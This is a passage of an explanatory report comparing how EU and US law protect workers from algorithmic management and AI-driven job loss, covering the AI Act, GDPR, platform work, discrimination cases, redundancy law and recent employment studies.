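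| What Ana can do in Dortmund | Legal basis | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse emotion recognition based on her face or voice | AI Act, Article 5 | National AI authorities | In force |
| Get a copy of her data and scores | GDPR, Article 15 | Data protection authorities and courts | In force, changes proposed |
| Contest a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities and courts | In force, changes proposed |
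| Have her works council negotiate over monitoring | German labour law | Conciliation boards and labour courts | In force |
| Learn of a high-risk system before her employer uses it | AI Act, Article 26 | National AI authorities | From 2 December 2027 |
| Get an explanation of a decision based on it | AI Act, Article 86 | Depends on national law | From 2 December 2027 |

### Couriers and drivers who work through an app

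EU law offers more to people who get their work through an app, as about 43 million people in the EU do. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes as the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. It does the following:

- It presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise.
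- It requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance.
- Only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel to talk to each other.

The directive also forbids platforms from processing any kind of data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, which goes further than the AI Act's ban. For example, a platform could not use software to look for signs of anger in a courier's text messages.

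Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Workers generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law, so couriers in Germany do not yet have the rights that couriers in Italy have.

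Couriers and drivers have won cases under laws older than the AI Act. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### The plan to change GDPR access rights

Six Uber drivers used the GDPR to request their data from the company, along with information on how it matched drivers with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this, and ruled similarly against Ola, an Indian competitor.

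In a related case, four drivers contested the closure of their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Three of them persuaded the court that no person had meaningfully reviewed the decision. Uber had not heard their side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

Workers may find it harder to win such cases if the EU adopts a second bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. It is separate from the AI amendment already in force, and Parliament was still discussing it in November 2026. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes two changes:

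1. A company could resist a request for data by arguing that the person wants it for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute.
2. A company could defend an automated decision as necessary even if a person could have made it instead.

The European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed text to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to prove abuse. This is a legal argument from a union-linked research body, and a court might read the new wording more narrowly. But the first change clearly favours employers, because employees who ask for monitoring data are often already in a dispute. Ana would have to convince a judge that she had the right reason for wanting her scores before she could see them.

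The institute's researchers argue that the second change would have put Uber in a stronger legal position. How much stronger depends on the rest of the text, including whether lawmakers keep the GDPR's current right to human review, which applies even when a contract justifies the automated decision. If they do, Uber could let software decide first but would still need a person to review the decision if a driver complained. The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but published no full impact assessment with it.

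### What happened to the rules on machinery

The July 2026 amendment did not change the employment entry in Annex III, so software that rates workers stays high-risk. But it moved AI in the forklifts and robots they work alongside to the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements there.

Lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that the change followed lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as automatic braking from the high-risk class.

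The Machinery Regulation has no comparable rules on training data or bias, but some of its requirements overlap. From January 2027, it will require manufacturers of partly autonomous machines whose behaviour changes through learning to make the machines record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year. It is less clear whether this requirement covers an AI brake on an ordinary forklift.

### The Quality Jobs Act

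The Commission had not published its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act by 7 December 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, had hoped to present it in early December. Finunions' *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026) and Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) both give 15 December as the date for the proposal. Teraz.sk also reports that unions are already asking the Commission to rework it.

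The consultation gives some idea of what the proposal might contain. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of the consultation's five subjects. The aim is to make automated decisions more transparent and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The other four subjects are health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement.

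According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it was still undecided in August whether the Act would be one directive or several measures. In July, the ETUC complained on industriAll Europe's website that the Commission's options included action without legislation. Agence Europe reported that the Commission promised Parliament "to respond with a legislative act", but made this conditional on the outcome of the consultation.

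Unions also have other priorities. On 1 December, the EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, and two other federations rallied 800 workers in Brussels to demand limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour agencies and more inspections. They said they would judge the Act on how it deals with subcontracting and agencies, so the Commission could satisfy them without doing much about management software.

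Employers' groups doubt that a new law is necessary. Bitkom (2026) says large industrial companies have planned shifts by computer for decades without endangering anyone's rights, and warns that a broad definition would cover those programs too. It wants duties to depend on how much harm a tool could do to workers. That test is sensible, but it does not always favour employers. A program that gives slow workers fewer hours would need close supervision even if it were 20 years old, while one that assigns shifts according to workers' preferences would need little.

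Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and stay responsible for software they buy. Like the ETUC, they also want unions to bargain over a system's design. Such a rule would be the first at EU level to let Ana's representatives challenge the speed target itself.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for governments to apply it came five years later. At the same pace, a directive proposed this month would not apply to Ana's warehouse until the end of 2031.

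### Applying for the same job in Ohio

No general federal law requires an American employer to tell Ana that software ranked her, or to explain why it rejected her. Federal law does prohibit all but the smallest companies from putting her at a disadvantage because of her age, sex, race, religion, national origin or disability, so she can contest the result if the software did this.

Ana would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has also recognised claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. A typical case has three steps:

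1. The applicant shows that the tool rejects people from a protected group at a much higher rate.
2. The employer must then show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use.

Suppose the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold that federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. Age discrimination cases are harder to win, because an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

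The first step is the main obstacle because Ana sees only her own rejection, while the company has everyone else's results. Before suing, she must also file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, within 300 days at most.

One early case succeeded because an applicant tested the software. She applied twice to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, with different dates of birth, and got an interview only when she appeared younger. The EEOC alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 Americans. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

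The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 might also help job applicants. It requires an employer that plans to reject someone because of an outside company's report to show the person the report first, and it lets the person dispute errors. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold, which sells software that ranks applicants, arguing that its scores are such reports. If the courts agree, American applicants could gain something close to the European right of access.

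### Getting a weekly rating in Ohio

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Ana's employer could therefore dismiss her over an inaccurate rating without breaking federal law, unless the rating was discriminatory or was used to punish her for doing something the law protects.

US labour law protects workers who act together, including those without a union. If Ana and her colleagues complained jointly about the software, the company could not legally punish them. A union could demand information about the ratings and bargain over how managers use them in discipline. These powers compare well with those of a German works council, but few private-sector workers in the United States have a union.

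Some US states regulate work quotas directly. Under a California law in force since 2022, large warehouses must give workers a written description of their quotas and, on request, 90 days of their own speed data. Warehouses may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give proper notice of quotas at two warehouses, and Amazon appealed. The EU's AI Act has no such limit on quotas.

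### Guidance withdrawn since 2025

The Biden administration had published explanations of how older laws apply to software at work. The Trump administration withdrew several of them in its first months:

| Agency | What the guidance covered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | How employers should check hiring software for discrimination | January 2025 |
| General counsel of the National Labor Relations Board | When electronic monitoring could illegally discourage workers from organising | February 2025 |
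| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Why outside companies' worker scores could fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | May 2025 |

None of these documents could create new law, so withdrawing them did not make discrimination legal. The change in enforcement matters more. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and the EEOC then decided to close pending charges that relied only on that theory. Ana could still sue, but she would have to find a lawyer and pay for a statistician herself, which few people would do over one rejection for a warehouse job.

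### Mobley v. Workday

A leading American case on hiring software tests whether the software's maker can be held liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminates, which the company denies.

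Workday argued that the employers who use its software make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue because Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had given it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who had used the platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period.

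These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates. Still, a collective case could solve the problem that Ana faces alone, since the plaintiffs can demand Workday's data and compare results across many employers. The AI Act places duties directly on the software's provider, so nobody in Europe will have to win a lawsuit to establish that those duties exist. But American plaintiffs may be able to examine a ranking system in detail before the European duties take effect.

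### Illinois, Colorado and New York City

Ana would have more specific rights in Chicago, Denver or New York than in Ohio.

| | Illinois | Colorado | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana may know | That the employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | That the employer uses such a tool, and the reasons for an adverse decision | That the employer uses such a tool, ten business days in advance, and the results of a yearly bias audit |
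| What she may contest | Discriminatory effects, first through the state agency and then in court | Wrong data, and the decision itself through human review where practicable | Nothing under this law |
| What she may refuse | AI analysis of a video interview | Nothing | Nothing, though she can ask for an alternative |
| Who enforces it | Department of Human Rights and the courts | Attorney general | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
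| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Enforced since July 2023 |

Illinois offers workers the best route to a remedy, because its law covers discriminatory effects, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has stopped pursuing. A worker has two years to file a complaint. An older Illinois law lets applicants refuse AI analysis of their video interviews, but an employer may then decline to consider them.

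Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, shortly before the law was due to take effect. The original would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The new law drops both duties and focuses on notice, explanations and review. Much of it resembles Articles 26 and 86 of the EU AI Act, and it will apply 11 months before those articles do.

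New York City's law requires an independent auditor to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish the results but can keep using the tool even if they show large disparities. The audit does not cover age bias, which Ana has most reason to suspect. The law also applies only to tools that weigh heavily in hiring or promotion decisions, so it usually would not cover her weekly ratings.

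From 1 January 2027, new privacy rules will require large employers in California to tell applicants and staff about automated tools that replace human decisions on hiring, pay or dismissal, and to explain on request how they used those tools. In some cases people will be able to opt out, which is closer to a right of refusal than anything a worker in Dortmund has.

### How much people use these rights

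New York City's law has produced the best evidence of what happens after a right takes effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the software. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because some use no such tools and each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Applicants and other outsiders cannot tell a company that has nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

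The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, which sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place, so even an applicant who knew about the law and suspected a violation might not have reached the department.

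A system that relies on complaints works badly when people do not know that software has judged them. App workers can more easily notice a deactivation because the app stops working. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Some deactivations are justified, but an error rate that high is a good argument for having a person review each one before it takes effect, as the Platform Work Directive requires.

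Europe has no comparable test of the AI Act's workplace rights, because most of them have not taken effect. The Uber cases show that people can enforce their GDPR rights if they have organised support and can wait a few years. The drivers went to court in 2020 and won their appeals in 2023. An employee who wants to know about next week's shifts needs a faster answer, and a works council or union representative inside the company is more likely to get one.

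Giving workers a say need not make the technology less useful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show that this holds generally, and German managers are used to dealing with works councils. An American warehouse without a union would first have to set up some form of consultation, which no federal law requires.

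## Job loss: what both approaches leave to other laws

Under the AI Act, software that helps a manager choose which workers to dismiss is a high-risk system. But the Act has no rule on whether the manager may replace a whole department with software. US federal AI policy also leaves that decision to employers. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Labor Department is to study AI's effect on jobs and support retraining, but none of Trump's AI orders limits layoffs.

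Redundancy law, most of it decades old, sets the limits on job cuts. It applies whether a company cuts jobs because of AI, a merger or a lost customer.

### Redundancy law in Europe

The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive dates from 1975. It applies when an employer plans to dismiss a large enough group for reasons unrelated to the individual workers. Each country chooses between two sets of thresholds, one of which is 20 people within 90 days. The employer must then:

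1. give workers' representatives its reasons in writing, along with the number and types of jobs it wants to cut
2. consult them, with the aim of reaching an agreement, on how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects
3. notify a public authority, and normally wait at least 30 days before the dismissals take effect

The employer can go ahead without an agreement, and the directive does not require severance pay. National laws often require more. In France, if a company with at least 50 employees wants to dismiss ten or more within 30 days, the labour authorities must first approve its plan for helping them. French employers must also consult staff representatives before introducing new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre made a company suspend its new AI tools because it had started using them before the consultation ended.

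### The WARN Act

The main American law on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, which requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' written notice before closing a site or carrying out a mass layoff. A layoff counts as "mass" if it affects at least 500 workers at one site, or at least 50 who make up at least a third of the staff there. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

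The law does not require employers to consult anyone or pay severance. Since most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, they do not have to show that the jobs have disappeared either. The thresholds are also easy to avoid. A company that dismissed 40 people from the same office every four months would never have to give notice.

### Cutting 200 office jobs in Dortmund and in Columbus

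Suppose an insurer has offices of 500 people each in Dortmund and Columbus, Ohio. It buys software that can process claims and decides to cut 200 jobs at each office. In both cities, one of those jobs belongs to a claims handler in her forties who has worked there for ten years and earns €4,000 a month in Dortmund or $4,000 in Columbus.

If the staff in Dortmund have elected a works council, the company must negotiate with it over whether, when and how to make the cuts. The council cannot veto the cuts, but if the two sides cannot agree on compensation, a conciliation board can impose a "social plan" that sets it. The company must also notify the employment agency, and dismissals can be invalid if it doesn't.

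The claims handler can then challenge her dismissal in a labour court within three weeks. The court would ask whether her job had really disappeared, whether the company had another vacancy for her, and whether it had considered age, length of service, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. It would not normally ask whether replacing people with software was a good idea.

In Columbus, the WARN Act applies because the 200 people losing their jobs are 40% of the office. If the office employed 700, the 200 layoffs would affect less than a third of the staff, and the company might not have to give notice unless the claims department counted as a separate operating unit. Ohio has had its own version of the law since September 2025, but it largely follows the federal one.

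| | Dortmund | Columbus |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company must inform | Works council, employment agency and workers | Workers, state and local government |
| Whether staff can negotiate | Yes, through the works council | Only if they have a union |
| Notice for the claims handler | Four months, after the negotiations | 60 days |
| Severance pay | About €20,000 under a common formula | None required |
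| Unemployment benefit | About €1,500 a month for up to 12 months | About $2,000 a month, before tax, for up to 26 weeks |

The German severance figure is based on half a month's pay per year of service, a common starting point, though social plans vary a lot. Many American companies also pay severance, usually in return for a promise not to sue. If a company asks a group of workers aged 40 or over to give up age discrimination claims, federal law says it must give them 45 days to decide and a list of the ages and job titles of the people selected. The claims handler in Columbus would also lose her employer's health insurance or have to pay for it herself.

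Retraining support can also depend on how many jobs are lost. An EU fund for displaced workers can help when at least 200 people lose their jobs in a restructuring, including one caused by automation. The closest American programme covered only jobs lost to foreign trade, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

German law therefore gives the claims handler more time, more money and some influence over the terms, but it is unlikely to save her job. Her severance equals five months' wages, so if the software can do her work cheaply, the company recovers that cost in about half a year.

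### What the employment studies have found

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

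They found no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in the other groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

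Critics have proposed other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. It argues that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home, and remote work spread at about the same time.

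Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for either factor, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This is their best evidence, since neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline.

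*You're (not) Hired*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, provides similar evidence from government records. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The paper also found that hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks.

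In October 2026, France's central bank published a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer existing contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI heavily did not have significantly more or fewer employees than other firms.

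The largest American figure comes from a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says the report found that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This is weaker evidence about AI than the payroll study, because the 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

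An Irish government report, quoted by Gizmodo, also found that employers were adjusting mainly through hiring. Redundancy law does little to address this, because it protects only people who already have jobs. A graduate whom the insurer never hires gets no notice, severance or works council representation, and often has not worked long enough to claim unemployment benefit. Strong protection against dismissal could make the problem worse if companies find it easier to stop recruiting than to negotiate a social plan.

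### Why these studies say nothing about AI regulation

The French and American results cannot be used to compare the two regulatory systems, because each study compares jobs within one country. The AI Act covers both French accountants and French gardeners, so a difference between them cannot show the Act's effect. Most of the Act's workplace duties have not taken effect, and none of them will stop an employer from replacing staff.

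The numbers also measure different things. The French study counts new permanent contracts, and the 19% refers to the number of people in work. Hiring can fall sharply in a year while employment changes much less.

CEPS's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program* describes a project that may allow a fairer comparison. It would repeat the American payroll study with European data from 2021 to 2025 and test whether European labour market institutions soften AI's effects. But it would still mainly measure the effects of dismissal rules and collective bargaining, not those of the AI Act.

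### Senator Sanders's estimate of 97 million jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Senate HELP Committee minority staff that Bernie Sanders commissioned, is much more alarming. It estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, more than 60% of the total. These would include 47% of jobs in truck driving, 64% in accounting and 89% in fast food and counter service.

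The staff produced the estimate in four steps:

1. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database of job descriptions.
2. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to rate how far technology could automate each task within ten years, from not at all to fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
4. They turned the score into a percentage of employees displaced, and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023.

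The last step is the weakest. Software that can do 64% of an accountant's tasks would not necessarily eliminate 64% of accountants' jobs, because employers might give accountants more clients, or cheaper accounting might attract new customers. The method also leaves out any new jobs and the cost of the machines. Employers would buy a robot that could do 61% of a janitor's work only if it were cheaper than the janitor. There is also little reason to trust a language model's ten-year forecast of technology.

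Both the summary and the main text of the report say that "no one knows exactly what will happen", and the report presents the figure as one possible future. It is less careful with some of its evidence about companies. The summary quotes UnitedHealth as expecting that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, later in the report, includes the words "to the best resource", so it is about routing calls, not necessarily answering them.

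Large job losses are still possible. Employment in 2026 cannot disprove a forecast for 2035, and AI may replace many more workers as it improves. But 97 million is a rough measure of how much work machines might become able to do, and politicians should not quote it as a prediction of unemployment.

### A shorter week and a tax on automation

The report's remedies include a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a tax on automation, worker-elected directors, employee share ownership, stronger unions and better unemployment insurance. These measures do not depend on the report's estimate, because a country could want most of them even if AI destroyed few jobs. They also deal more directly with job loss than the pause on new models that Sanders has proposed.

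The shorter week would share out the remaining work. If software took over a fifth of the work in the insurer's office, all 500 employees could work 32 hours instead of 40, and nobody would have to leave. But the company would pay the same wages plus the cost of the software, so it would have little reason to buy the software. In businesses where AI saved less time, labour would cost 25% more per hour, and some employers would cut staff. France's move to a 35-hour week around 2000 coincided with about 350,000 new jobs, according to an official estimate. But the government also cut employers' payroll contributions, and economists still disagree about how many of the jobs came from the shorter hours.

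Senator Bernie Sanders's office describes the "robot tax" as a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, with the revenue going to the workers harmed. It would be hard to decide who owes it. An insurer that replaced 200 employees with software would pay, but a new competitor that had used software from the start would not, because it had replaced nobody. Companies that stopped hiring might also avoid the tax, although they are the main concern in the employment studies.

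Ending subsidies for automation would be simpler. The staff report says the 2025 budget law expanded tax breaks for business investment by $360 billion over ten years. Reversing that expansion would not require defining a robot, but it would also raise the cost of investments that create jobs.

Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three Democratic presidents, has proposed using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. This would help young people who cannot find a first job more than severance pay or a tax on layoffs would. But it would cost a lot, and a former claims handler may not want to become a carer.

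### Making employers report AI layoffs

The staff report also recommends extending the WARN Act to smaller layoffs and making companies say when automation is the reason. In November 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a broader bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled for the same reason. The department would publish the results.

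The case for these bills is that nobody has this information. Researchers can see that fewer young people work in occupations exposed to AI, but they can't see why a particular company stopped hiring them. Better data would help governments decide where to pay for retraining and whether unemployment insurance needs more money. The question about unfilled jobs is especially useful because a record of layoffs alone would miss most of what the studies have found.

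The main objection is that companies would choose their own explanation for job cuts. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and DG Trésor, the French Treasury, says that employers sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company that fears bad publicity will leave AI out of its explanation. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and by early 2026 none of the employers that had filed notices had answered yes. One of them was Amazon, whose chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink its corporate workforce. He later said that the company's layoffs that autumn were not really driven by AI.

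Even an honest employer may not know why each job was lost. If the insurer loses a big client in the same month it installs its software, no one can say exactly which of the 200 jobs went for which reason. Europe has a similar problem. The redundancy directive already requires employers to give their reasons, but they can give "restructuring" as the reason for almost any job cut.

Legislators could get better information by asking companies for facts instead of motives. Companies could report which AI systems they introduced in the past year, what work those systems do, and how many people of each age they hired and employed in each occupation. Researchers could then compare companies that adopted a tool with similar ones that did not. This would take more paperwork than ticking a box, so it would make sense to start with large employers, which already keep most of these records for payroll.
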